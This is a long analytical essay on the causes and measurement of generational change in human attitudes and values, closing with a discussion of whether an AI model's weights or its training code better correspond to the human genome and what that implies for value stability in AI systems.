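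This design assumes that the two populations were alike before 1945. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that they differed in some ways. The border followed old state and provincial boundaries. In the December 1924 election, left-wing parties won 40.6% of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany, against 25.4% in the western ones. About a fifth of the eastern population later moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked communism were probably more likely to go.

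Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln anticipated the point about migration. They argued that if migration had merely sorted people by their views, those who stayed would have kept their views after 1990, but many did not. This is good evidence that adults adapt to a new system, at least for some years, but it doesn't show how much of the 1997 gap communism caused. Even the wide gap among the oldest people may not be due to communism, because they spent part of their youth in a region that already voted further left.

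### Television and family size

Brazilian women had 6.3 children on average in 1960 and 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no population policy and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over the same period, most of the country began watching soap operas made by one network, Rede Globo. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, compared births across 3,475 areas before and after Globo's signal arrived, which happened in different years in different places. According to the published results quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had about the same effect. Over 30 childbearing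 years, that would mean about 0.15 fewer children per woman. Globo's expansion accounts for only roughly 7% of the national decline in fertility.

La Ferrara and colleagues found no fall in births before Globo's signal arrived, and coverage in neighbouring areas did not predict local births. Governments had also awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours. All this makes it less likely that Globo expanded first into places where families were already shrinking.

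The content of the programmes seems to have mattered as well as television itself. A rival network that broadcast imported Mexican and American shows had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was stronger among women close in age to that year's leading characters, and after plots about people rising in society. Parents also named children after the characters. In areas with the signal, the 20 most popular baby names had a 33% chance of including at least one from that year's soap operas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. But the census recorded births, not attitudes, so it can't show whether viewers came to want smaller families or already wanted them and learned from the screen that other people lived that way.

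A study in India measured attitudes directly, but its evidence is weaker. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster reported in 2009 that the arrival of cable television in Indian villages made women less tolerant of wife-beating, reduced the preference for sons and gave women more say in household decisions, all within about a year. Their survey covered 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, but the estimates rest on the 21 that got cable during that time.

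Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results with the original data and code, but found that cable had no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. The measure of tolerance combined answers about six situations in which a husband might beat his wife, and the answers about three of them did not change. Answers changed most on a question about a wife who misuses household money, which Jensen and Oster had wrongly reported as being about a wife whose family fails to provide expected jewellery. Without that question, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also warn that because so few villages changed, some of the significant results may be false positives.

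### Schooling and religion

When a government raises the school-leaving age, some pupils have to stay in school who could have left if they had been born slightly earlier. Researchers can compare these pupils later in life with people born just before the change, and use places that changed their laws at other times to account for the general trend. Hungerman (2014), in *The effect of education on religion*, applied this approach to Canadian laws and found that an extra year of schooling made people 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion. Mocan and Pogorelova, in *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs*, studied reforms in 11 European countries, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and found that more schooling lowered religiosity, attendance at services and private prayer.

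At the Canadian rate, Denmark's 26-point gap in religious affiliation between older and younger adults would require six and a half extra years of schooling per person, probably far more than the actual difference. Education may also change a society in ways that don't show up when neighbouring cohorts are compared, for instance if educated people make unbelief respectable for everyone.

What schools teach matters too. Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2022), in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, studied the German states, which stopped requiring religious education at different times. As adults, pupils affected by the change prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to be church members. They also held more egalitarian views of gender roles, married less and had fewer children. But their ethical and political values did not change, so much of a person's religious life can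 weaken without a general change in values.

### Four explanations

These studies identify particular causes but don't explain why so many attitudes moved in the same direction. The most influential general theory comes from Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey. He assumed that people prioritize whatever is scarce, and that their priorities largely settle before adulthood. In his theory, people who grow up with hunger or war will value order, obedience and religious reassurance, while those who take survival for granted will care more about self-expression and be more tolerant of unusual ways of living. If this is right, values should change mainly as younger generations replace older ones, decades after living standards rise, and a long period of insecurity should reverse the change.

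A second account, from Stolz and colleagues, explains how parents pass on religion. It draws on the idea that people are more readily believed when they back up their words with actions that are hard to fake. Since nobody can see a god, a parent's weekly attendance or fasting gives a child important evidence that the parent's faith is sincere. As medicine and the welfare state take over work that religion once did, parents may still teach their faith but stop making sacrifices for it, and their children come to care less. Practice should therefore decline a generation before belief, and devout parents should be much better at keeping their children in the faith than parents who only profess it. The surveys behind the three-stage model are consistent with this order of decline, but they did not link parents with their own children, so they do not test this mechanism.

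Pontus Strimling and co-authors proposed in 2019 that moral arguments drive the change. Liberals and conservatives both find arguments about harm and fairness convincing, while arguments from authority, loyalty or purity appeal mainly to conservatives. Positions that people can defend with arguments about harm and fairness should therefore gain ground in both groups, and those with a greater advantage in such arguments should gain it faster. They found that this advantage predicted the direction and speed of change on many moral questions over four decades of American polling.

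A simplified version shows what the theory rules out. Let *p* be the share of people who hold a position. Each year, arguments persuade a fraction *a* of its opponents to adopt it and a fraction *b* of its supporters to give it up:

yearly change in *p* = *a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*

Support then moves towards *a* / (*a* + *b*) and levels off there. If *a* is 3% and *b* is 1%, a position that starts with 10% support has 32% after ten years, 56% after thirty, and eventually 75%. Support keeps moving in the same direction as long as the arguments keep the same force.

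On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that norms are harder to test than tools. A farmer can try a new plough on one field, and the neighbours can see whether it works. A norm about marriage or child-rearing works only if a community shares it, so the test is whether whole communities that hold it thrive or fail. Wealth, science and fast communication have sped up the testing of technology, he argues, but nothing comparable has sped up the testing of norms, which now change much faster than they used to. Some societies have copied the habits of more successful ones, but activists within a society have started much of the change, and winning a campaign is a poor guide to whether the new norm will help the society last.

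Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, quotes a fuller version of the argument. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into one worldwide elite culture, leaving fewer alternatives for selection to act on. Because of peace, health and wealth, cultures hardly ever die out. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, and this takes centuries to work. Hanson therefore expects norms to drift away from what helps a society survive.

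### Reversals and exceptions

The recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations is hard to explain with Inglehart's theory, because it happened within about three years and in every age group, too fast for a process that works through childhood. Adult insecurity from the pandemic and rising prices doesn't fit either, since it should also have lowered approval of abortion, which rose. The fall is also a problem for the moral-argument model, because in the equation above support can turn down only if *a* falls or *b* rises. Politicians might have changed which arguments came to mind by linking the subject to newer disputes, but defending the model this way would require evidence that the arguments changed before opinion did.

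The model better explains attitudes that did not change. Disapproval of extramarital affairs has stayed almost universal, which the model predicts if the best argument against them is the harm they do. The model also fits the finding that attitudes on subjects people find hard to discuss change more through cohort replacement, because arguments can only persuade adults who hear them. However, people asked today may find it easier to think of good arguments for a position most people already accept, in which case their ratings of the arguments would partly reflect the change they are supposed to explain.

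The religious revival in Russia and other eastern post-communist countries followed an economic collapse, as Inglehart would expect. But Poland and the Czech Republic also went through an abrupt economic transition and had no comparable revival. Parents' example explains the revival even less well, since many children raised under communism had rarely seen their parents make sacrifices for their religion. The nationalism behind the revival seems to have given people a reason to be religious that did not depend on their upbringing at home.

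Israel fits the account of parental transmission much better, since many of its younger adults have parents who observe strict religious rules. Judged by its wealth, the country should be secularising, but Stolz and colleagues note that tensions with Muslim populations, inside and outside its borders, keep religion important to many Israelis. A follower of Inglehart could count those tensions as insecurity, but the theory becomes hard to test if any kind of threat can count.

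Attitudes moved differently in Hong Kong and Canada despite similar gains in wealth, which also suggests that wealth isn't enough to explain the change. Arguments about harm and fairness are available in both places, so Strimling's model would need to include who makes them and who is allowed to answer.

Of the four explanations, the moral-argument model best explains which American attitudes changed and which did not. Security and parental practice better explain why religion declines slowly and mostly between generations. All four can be partly right, because they concern different attitudes and stages of life.

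### Learning or drift

The moral-argument model is the only one in which value change is mainly learning. If people changed their minds because they heard better arguments, their grandparents might have agreed had they heard the same arguments. Change should also slow down once most people have heard them, and societies with access to the same arguments should become more alike. Persuasive arguments can be wrong, so the new values may not be better even if this model is right.

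Inglehart describes something closer to adaptation. People respond to real conditions without discovering that the old values were mistaken, and their descendants could return to those values if life became dangerous again. The account of religious transmission involves both learning and loss. Parents may learn that medicine cures diseases better than prayer does, but children who never see anyone make sacrifices for the religion may drop it without having weighed it. Hanson counts such failures to pass on habits among the bad kinds of change that older societies worked to prevent.

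In Hanson's own theory the change is drift, meaning that it is undirected with respect to a culture's survival. Drift in this sense can still move steadily in one direction. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 46.5 points between 1973 and 2018. Random steps add up only with the square root of their number, so if acceptance had gone up or down by one point at random each year, it would typically have ended about 7 points from where it started. Something was therefore pushing it steadily upward. Activists or glamorous soap opera characters can push values this way without anyone having tested whether the change helps the culture survive.

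Drift of this kind has no natural stopping point, and earlier generations would have no particular reason to approve of the result. The Brazilian evidence gives this explanation some support. Parents who name a baby after a television character are copying someone prominent, and they may have chosen small families because prominent characters had them. But they may also have judged, correctly, that having fewer children would help the family get ahead.

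### Are the changes maladaptive?

Hanson's main evidence of harm is falling birth rates. Rising loneliness, addiction and mental illness are less certain signs. Hanson expects that if birth rates stay low, the population will shrink, innovation will stop within 50 to 100 years, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will build the next civilisation over several centuries.

Nothing Human agrees that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts this forecast, which relies on economic models in which innovation depends on the number of people. Charles Jones, the economist behind one of these models, wrote that its results "are not a forecast". The cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think universities and research institutions have made innovation much less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics.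 Nothing Human also expects technology to change society so much in the next century that projecting today's birth rates that far ahead is of little use.

A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias disputes that the changes were maladaptive and sees many of them as corrections of error. On this view, Copernicus questioned whether the Earth was at the centre of things, and later thinkers asked the same about particular races, classes and sexes. If so, activists corrected norms roughly as scientists corrected astronomy, and the absence of selection between whole societies matters less. Hanson concedes that past cultural evolution may have given people unknown ways of choosing activists whose proposals turn out well. But people disagree about what would count as checking a norm, whereas astronomers can check a theory by observing the sky.

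The global divergence in survey answers described earlier also casts some doubt on the idea of a single world culture. Hanson could reply that the claim is about elites, and that the great loss of variety happened before these surveys began. Both replies are reasonable, but they also mean the surveys offer little support for this part of the theory.

Hanson calls a norm "adaptive" if it helps a culture survive and spread, but people may endorse a norm after careful thought even if it fails that test. Nothing Human describes a circularity in Hanson's position. Hanson wants to keep selection from eliminating valued parts of modern culture, such as truth-seeking, but also holds that refusing to let selection work is what endangers that culture. A couple who choose to have two children rather than six may be reducing their culture's share of the future population, but they have made a mistake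 only if they cared about that share.

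## Did basic values change, or only beliefs and what people will say?

Most of the long-term change in survey answers probably reflects real changes in attitude, with only a small part due to concealed opinions and random error. It is harder to tell whether people's basic values, the standards they hold as ends in themselves, also changed. Concern for other people looks fairly constant, but obedience and religious devotion seem to have become less important as ends in themselves.

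### Three ways to give a new answer

People can change their answer because they have learned something, as when a child stops eating meat after finding out where it comes from. Similarly, an adult who condemned homosexuality as a wilful choice may stop once they come to believe that nobody chooses their orientation.

Sometimes the facts change. Suppose a woman in 1955 disapproves of sex before marriage because it often leaves a young mother without support. Thirty years later, with reliable contraception easy to get, she sees little wrong with it. She judged the risk correctly both times, and she cared about young mothers throughout.

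Or people may think what they thought before but feel less free to say so. A man who disliked the idea of a gay manager might have told an interviewer so in 1985 and deny it today, even though his attitude hasn't changed.

### Concealed attitudes

A *list experiment* lets researchers estimate how many people hide a view, because respondents can reveal it without individually admitting to it. *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017) describes one conducted online with 2,516 Americans in November 2012. Half of them saw four statements unrelated to the sensitive question, such as having played a lot of video games as a child, and reported only how many were true of them. They then answered the sensitive question directly. The other half saw the same four statements plus the sensitive one, and reported only the total.

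Someone who reports a total of three has not revealed which three. But if people with four statements average 2.0 and people with five average 2.8, then about 80% of the second group must have counted the extra statement. The results for attitudes were:

| View | Asked directly | Estimated from the lists | Difference, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not be happy with a gay, lesbian or bisexual manager | 16.2% | 27.0% | +10.8 (±7.4) |
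| Discrimination in hiring should not be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% | +10.3 (±6.5) |
| Same-sex couples should not be allowed to adopt | 12.9% | 18.8% | +5.9 (±6.7) |
| The law should not recognise same-sex marriage | 18.8% | 23.0% | +4.2 (±6.2) |
| People can change their sexual orientation if they choose | 22.2% | 15.2% | −7.0 (±6.9) |

The participants were anonymous and used their own computers, so privacy alone does not make people candid. Coffman and colleagues also tried the method on eight statements that nobody has a reason to hide, and seven showed no significant difference. The last row of the table is puzzling, but the sensitive answer there is "yes", and they found that the method works less well in such cases.

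Hidden opposition can make support appear to rise only if more people hide their views over time. Reported support for legal same-sex marriage rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, and the best estimate of hidden opposition in 2012 is about a tenth of that. Even if nobody hid their opposition in 1996 and 10% of adults did in 2022, which is near the top of the estimate's margin of error, about 34 points of the rise would still be real.

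That calculation is rough, because the sample was younger and more liberal than the country, and the pressure to conceal may have grown after 2012. Some supporters may also have hidden their views in 1996, which would make the real rise smaller. People also seem to hide more when a question is personal. Two fifths of those unhappy about a gay manager did not admit it when asked directly. The share of Americans who say they would be very upset to have a gay or lesbian child may therefore be too low, and further off than the marriage figures.

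### Attitudes that are harder to disguise

The *Implicit Association Test* measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. They use the same key for pleasant words and gay people in one round, and for pleasant words and straight people in another. The score is the difference in average response time between the rounds, divided by the spread of the person's response times, so zero means they were equally fast in both. People can control their answers on a questionnaire more easily than they can control fraction-of-a-second differences in their response times.

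Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes IV*, analysed more than 7.1 million tests of implicit and stated attitudes that Americans took on a public website between 2007 and 2020. Implicit bias against gay people fell by 65% and implicit racial bias by 26%, largely as they had forecast from earlier data. The latest update, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), runs to the end of 2024. Over the whole period, the average score for sexuality fell from 0.31 to 0.12, and the score for race from 0.33 to 0.25.

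If Americans had only learned to hide their dislike of gay people, their sorting speeds should have stayed about the same. Practice at such tests probably doesn't explain the change, because the score for preferring young people to old ones was 0.44 at both ends of the period. The evidence on race is less clear. On average, respondents now report no preference between Black and white people, yet the implicit score has fallen by only a quarter. Some respondents may be concealing a preference, or automatic associations may change more slowly than considered opinions. The test may also pick up associations common in their culture that they reject.

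In the update, the sexuality score rose slightly between 2021 and 2024, from 0.11 to 0.12. It rose from 0.02 to 0.07 among the youngest respondents and from 0.33 to 0.39 among conservatives, while liberals' scores did not change. So the drop in acceptance that pollsters found in those years probably reflects more than people becoming franker about opinions they already held. The overall rise is small, though, and nearly all the monthly averages stayed within the widest range of the earlier forecasts. Everyone in the data also chose to visit the website or had to for a course or job. Charlesworth and colleagues reweighted the sample by age, gender, race, education and politics, but this can't correct for every way these people are unusual.

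### How much of the movement is noise

People also give different answers to the same question for no lasting reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past drinking. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, an average of 6% to 20% of the answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual choice.

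Answers varied most when the choice was hard. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, found that people made their usual choice about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, but 86 to 88% of the time when opinion was divided.

Variation on this scale makes individuals look more changeable than they are. If someone departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, their answers in two interviews will differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, even though they have not changed their mind. This fits the panel surveys, in which most changes in answers were temporary.

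It has the opposite effect on a population's average. Let *p* be the share of people whose usual answer is "yes", and *q* the chance that anyone gives the opposite of their usual answer. Then

observed share = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

With *q* at 10%, a real rise from 10% to 90% would appear in surveys as a rise from 18% to 82%. Independent errors therefore make a long trend look smaller, but they can't create one.

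Some of the instability in the kidney studies may not be error. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model of each person's choices in each session, and the models matched slightly less closely the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They might have been working out what they thought, or they might have been tired and looking for a shortcut. We can't tell which from their choices alone, so the figure of 6 to 20% is best read as an upper limit on noise for questions of this kind.

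### A similar ranking in most countries

Attitudes could really change while basic values stay the same, and some of the best evidence that values are stable comes from comparing countries. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used surveys from 63 nations in which people rated the importance of several dozen values as guiding principles in their lives, and grouped these values into Schwartz's ten types. On average, people ranked benevolence first, which covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty to those close to them. Self-direction and universalism, a concern for equality and the welfare of everyone, came next. Power came last, just below tradition.

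National averages closely followed this order. In 13 nations with at least roughly representative samples, the mean correlation between a country's ratings and the average of the others was 0.92. Results for teachers and students in more than 50 nations were similar. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that every society has to keep its members cooperating and working, so parents and teachers everywhere encourage values that help with this. If they are right, the same pressures would have acted on earlier generations.

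But the study compares places, not dates, and a high correlation leaves room for the very change at issue. Take a ranking of ten values in which self-direction is second and conformity fifth, and swap the two. The rank correlation between the old order and the new one is

1 − 6 × (3² + 3²) / (10 × 99) = 0.89

A society could therefore switch from ranking conformity well above self-direction to ranking it well below, and its new ranking of values would still be about as similar to its old one as a typical country's ranking is to the world average.

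Some of the samples did have roughly the swapped order. In all the Black African samples of teachers and students, people put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight, and so did students in Fiji and the Philippines. These priorities resemble those of the Middletown mothers of 1924, who chose strict obedience and loyalty to the church far more often than independence. The resemblance is loose because the questions differed, but it makes it more plausible that American priorities were once in a different order.

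Surveys that track the same ten values over time show slow change. *Trends in Value Priorities Across Western Europe* (Mentus, 2024) analysed answers given between 2002 and 2020 by more than 240,000 people in 12 countries. Benevolence, universalism, self-direction and hedonism became slightly more important, while security, conformity, achievement and power became slightly less so. Tradition did not change significantly, although religion was declining in much of the region. *Human Values* (Casanova) reports a larger shift in 13 EU countries between 2002 and 2018, including a change in which values ranked highest. The two findings are compatible, because values with nearly equal ratings can swap ranks after a small change. Neither study covers the decades when attitudes to sex and child-rearing changed most.

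The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert showed in 2023 that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and that people have believed this for at least 70 years. Yet people's reports of the current morality of those around them had not become worse over time, so the decline seems to be an illusion. This is evidence that everyday kindness and honesty have held steady, but it doesn't show that people still rank their values in the same order. People may also judge their neighbours by the standards of the day, in which case their reports would not reveal a gradual change in those standards.

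### Obedience, purity and devotion

In the moral-argument model, concern about harm and fairness stays constant, and new attitudes are new applications of it. The model works well for someone who comes to accept same-sex marriage after seeing that it hurts nobody, but less well for values that have little to do with harm.

Perhaps Middletown's mothers always wanted their children to do well, but obedience helped a child to succeed in 1924 and independence helped more in 1978. If so, parents whose jobs involve following orders should favour obedience, which fits the gap between the town's working-class and business-class mothers. But most of the change happened within classes, so this explanation needs evidence that conditions or beliefs within each class changed enough to produce it. It also leaves out parents who thought that a good child honours its father and mother whether or not this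 brings any advantage.

Ideas of sexual purity are even harder to reduce to a concern about harm. Some people who condemned same-sex relations in 1973 expected bad consequences and could later learn that they were wrong. Others thought such relations were degrading even if nobody suffered. Evidence that these relations were harmless could not have changed their minds, because their objection was not based on harm. Either purity came to matter less to people like them, or they and later generations stopped seeing these relations as impure. Without a record of people's reasons, we don't know how many held this second view.

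People can leave a religion simply because their beliefs changed, since there is little point in worshipping a god they think does not exist. But if religious decline usually begins with attendance, as the three-stage model holds, many people stop going to services while still calling religion very important. A believer who thinks people owe God worship for its own sake would see giving it up to have Sunday mornings free as putting something else first. That believer would not accept that a grandchild who volunteers at a food bank is pursuing the same value by other means.

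### Making the claim testable

A defender of constant values can always reply that these people were after something deeper, such as a good life or whatever is for the best. Standard decision theory makes the reply easy, because it treats a person's values as fixed and explains new choices by new beliefs. In a simple version, the worth of an act is

worth = Σ *P*(*s*) × *v*(*s*)

where *P*(*s*) is how likely the person thinks it is that the world is in state *s*, and *v*(*s*) is how good the act would be in that state.

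Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that God wants her in church each week, and doing what God wants is worth 10 to her. Going to church is then worth 5, more than the 2 she would get from a free morning, so she goes. Her granddaughter stays home because church is worth only 0.5 to her. The granddaughter may still value doing what God wants at 10 but put the chance at 5%, in which case only a belief has changed. Or she may put the chance at 50% but value doing what God wants at 1, in which case only a value has changed. Church is worth 0.5 to her in both cases, so her choice doesn't show which one changed.

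Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring the belief on its own. If women of both generations were equally confident about what God wants but went to church at different rates, and going took them equally little time and effort, the difference in attendance would come from how much devotion matters to them. Likewise, anyone who thinks contraception caused the new tolerance of premarital sex should expect tolerance to have risen earlier where contraception arrived earlier, and to fall again if contraception became unavailable.

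A claim that some basic value has stayed constant must also name that value specifically enough for survey results to contradict it. "People everywhere put benevolence first" is specific enough, and the results from the Black African samples contradict it. "People have always wanted what is best" is too vague to test because it is compatible with every possible survey result.

The kidney studies suggest a more direct test. Participants see the relevant facts on screen, so any two who accept those facts and still consistently choose differently must be weighing them differently. Researchers could ask successive cohorts to choose between an obedient child and an independent one, told that both would be equally happy, healthy and successful. If the preference for independence came only from beliefs about what helps a child do well, it should disappear, and people born in 1940 and 2000 should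 answer alike.

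## Which part of an AI system corresponds to the genome?

The genome has more in common with the code that trains a model than with the model's weights. The weights are more like the connections in an adult's brain, though these keep changing throughout life. Because the weights mostly don't play the part that the genome plays in people, the change in human values under a nearly constant genome has limited bearing on AI systems with fixed weights.

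### Two ways to match the parts

The four-step argument matches the genome with the weights, and culture with context and memory. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, takes a similar view of long-running AI agents and divides them into five layers: pretraining on a huge body of text, further training that shapes the agent's behaviour, its written description of itself, its memory, and any later changes to its weights. Tallam calls pretraining "closest to an inherited biological endowment" because it supplies broad abilities that the agent cannot alter. The further training, too, sets only the agent's starting point if the layers above it can change.

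Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, matches the genome with the training code instead. Pope describes three levels in any learning system. The top level is a largely fixed set of instructions for learning. In an AI system, this is the code that defines the network's structure, calculates its reward or error, and adjusts its weights. In a person, it is the genome, which lays out the brain's regions and the rules by which its connections change. The middle level is what the system has learned, stored in the weights or the brain's connections. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this learning to the present situation.

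Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety, had proposed much the same match in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In his example of a program that plays Pac-Man, the genome corresponds to the code for training and running the program, learning over a lifetime corresponds to the training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained program.

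| | Human generations | Genome as weights | Genome as training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a new member | A child | A new session of the same model | A newly trained model |
| What is fixed | The genome | The weights | The architecture, learning rule and reward |
| What learns | The brain's connections, throughout life | Nothing inside the model; only its context and notes change | The weights, during training |
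| What passes to new members | Genes from parents; language and customs from society | Identical weights, plus any stored notes | The code, plus training text, some of it from earlier models |
| How fast new members replace old ones | About 30 years per generation | Minutes to days | Months to years |
| Who or what selects | Natural selection among genes; parents, peers and institutions among customs | The developer chooses the weights; the agent, its users and its operator choose the notes | The developer chooses the code, the data and which model to release |

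### Brains that learn and weights that don't

The main flaw in treating the genome as weights is that a person's genome is fixed but their synapses, the connections between neurons, are not. A woman born in 1960 started life with genes similar to her grandmother's, but she grew a new brain, which learned its values from different surroundings. Each generation is therefore closer to a model retrained on new data than to a model with fixed weights that is given notes about the changes.

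Pope makes this point about a longer stretch of history. Modern people have similar reward circuits to their ancestors, but they ate ice cream, found it rewarding and came to want more. Pope describes this as training "a fresh version of the same system" on different data. Writers on AI risk often treat it instead as a single system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in a new one, where it wants ice cream instead of gazelle meat, although nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one trained system does across two kinds of input, so anyone who confuses the two cases will expect too much instability from a deployed model.

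The same reasoning applies to grandparents and grandchildren. Let S be a person's synapses, G the genome and E everything the person has experienced. For an AI system, let W be the weights, K the training code and D the training data. Then

S = l(G, E) and W = t(K, D)

where l and t stand for the two learning processes. The human record shows that different E can produce very different S, and so different values, even when G is nearly constant. The counterpart in AI is that the same code trained on different data produces a model with different values, which hardly anyone doubts. The worry about fixed weights concerns a later stage, where conduct is B = g(W, C) and only the context C changes. The matching human evidence would have to come from people whose synapses had stopped changing, and no healthy person is like that.

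In the 2021 essay, Byrnes notes that people constantly update their knowledge, even during a conversation. Without this, a person would be "like an amnesiac", with only the knowledge and habits they had already learned. Byrnes contrasts this with GPT-3, then a leading language model, which did not learn this way while in use. A current model can still reconcile two conflicting ideas within a session, but the next session starts without the result unless someone or something saves it.

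The closest human comparison may be a person who cannot form lasting memories but keeps a diary. Suppose one entry reads "I have given up meat because animals suffer", and the diarist reads it each morning and refuses bacon. The entry may persuade them again each time, or they may only be following an instruction they wrote themselves. If they lose the diary, they will probably eat bacon again, whereas someone whose brain had changed would still refuse it.

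Even so, fixed weights do not guarantee stable conduct. Pope's comparison involves one system and two sets of inputs from outside, but an agent with persistent memory writes some of its own inputs. A pocket calculator's circuits never change, yet if someone keeps doubling a number on it, the result is soon far larger than the original. An agent that rewrites its notes after every session also feeds its output back in as input. Whether its conduct drifts or returns to where it started depends on what it does with the notes.

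### Are values beyond the genome's reach?

Treating the genome as training code also assumes that genes shape how people learn values but don't set the values directly. Alex Turner, who developed this view with Pope, argues for it in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* by comparing the brain to a neural network. It is hard to scan a trained network and find its concept of a tree. Similarly, a person's concept of death probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes cannot simply link that concept to fear.

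The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that Turner's argument comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Behaviour geneticists have found that human values are heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise as people grow up. Miller would expect it to fall if genes only set up the brain before birth and experience did the rest. He also thinks Turner's argument would wrongly rule out the evolution of hearts and retinas. Genes have no access to the finished organs, but evolution produced both because gene variants that built slightly better ones spread.

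Pope replies that genes can have a large influence without specifying values one by one. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope guessed that genes and environment each account for about half of the variation in a typical trait. Genes might affect religiousness, for example, by making awe more rewarding for some people than for others. People who find awe more rewarding might be drawn to worship, or to spirituality outside any religion, depending on where they grew up.

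Byrnes, commenting on Miller's essay, uses the same idea to explain why heritability rises with age. A child called Alice, for example, might have innate rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but never hear any at home. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more, so she comes across such ideas and finds that they suit her. Her genes are the same, but she has had more chances to find what they incline her towards.

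Pope's best example of how genes might attach value to something they cannot describe is a rat experiment he discussed on AXRP. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although it had never given them anything they liked. Pope thinks the rats' genes set up a part of the brain that learns to predict the taste of salt, and another inherited circuit that makes whatever predicts that taste attractive when the body lacks salt. This would let the genes make the sprayer attractive without containing a description of it.

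The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Miller's evidence shows that genes have some influence on values, and Pope never claimed otherwise. It doesn't show that genes fix a person's values, since even heritable attitudes can change greatly between generations.

If the genome contains as much about values as Miller thinks, the history of human values is in one way more worrying for AI. People's attitudes changed a great deal even though they inherited many dispositions, and trained weights also contain many dispositions. If Pope is right that genes supply little more than a learning process and some rewards, changes between generations are much less surprising and give little reason to expect similar changes in a model that has already been trained.

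### Megabytes and terabytes

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the units in which DNA stores information. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits to record, which makes the whole genome about 775 megabytes. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up about two terabytes, roughly 2,600 times as much. Byrnes puts the number of synapses in a human brain at about 100 trillion, which would take 12.5 terabytes even at one bit each. By this measure, the weights of a large model are much closer to an adult's synapses than to the genome.

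The gap suggests that a genome and a set of weights can fix different amounts of detail. In the comments on Miller's essay, Byrnes imagines someone listing 5,000 things they like, including a brand of chocolate, a river and a neighbour called Dani. There cannot be a gene for each one. Genes that affect taste and the sense of beauty may help explain the chocolate and the river, but experience has to supply the rest. Byrnes guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the brain's innate reward circuits, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants. Weights can store judgements at that level of detail, so freezing them could fix far more of a value system than a fixed genome does.

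Raw size is still a poor measure of how much structure a genome can specify. A commenter on Miller's essay argued that the brain must learn most of its structure because the genome is so small, and another replied that a short program can produce a very large output. For example, a few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi. But a short program cannot produce a billion digits that follow no pattern unless it gets them from somewhere else.

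Development also depends on information outside the genome. Miller cites the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that the genome "offloads" information onto reliable features of the world. Genes need not specify everything about space and time, because every child will meet solid objects that fall when dropped. Some values may also depend on such features. If a disposition developed reliably only because every child grew up among close kin, it may develop differently in children who do not, even with the same genes.

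Some important features of a value system also take very little information to specify. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank Schwartz's ten basic values, so 22 bits can record any one ranking. The genome could hold hundreds of millions of such rankings. It is harder to connect a ranking to concepts such as tradition or independence, which each brain has to learn for itself.

Two terabytes of weights need not contain one settled set of values. Most of that space may hold grammar, facts and programming skills. The weights can also hold several sets of values, with the context determining which one the model expresses. On the AXRP podcast, Pope described a training method in which developers label passages of text as showing good or bad behaviour, and the model learns to produce both kinds. Developers then put the "good" label at the start of the model's context to get good behaviour, but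 the same weights would produce bad behaviour after the other label.

### Byrnes's demigod

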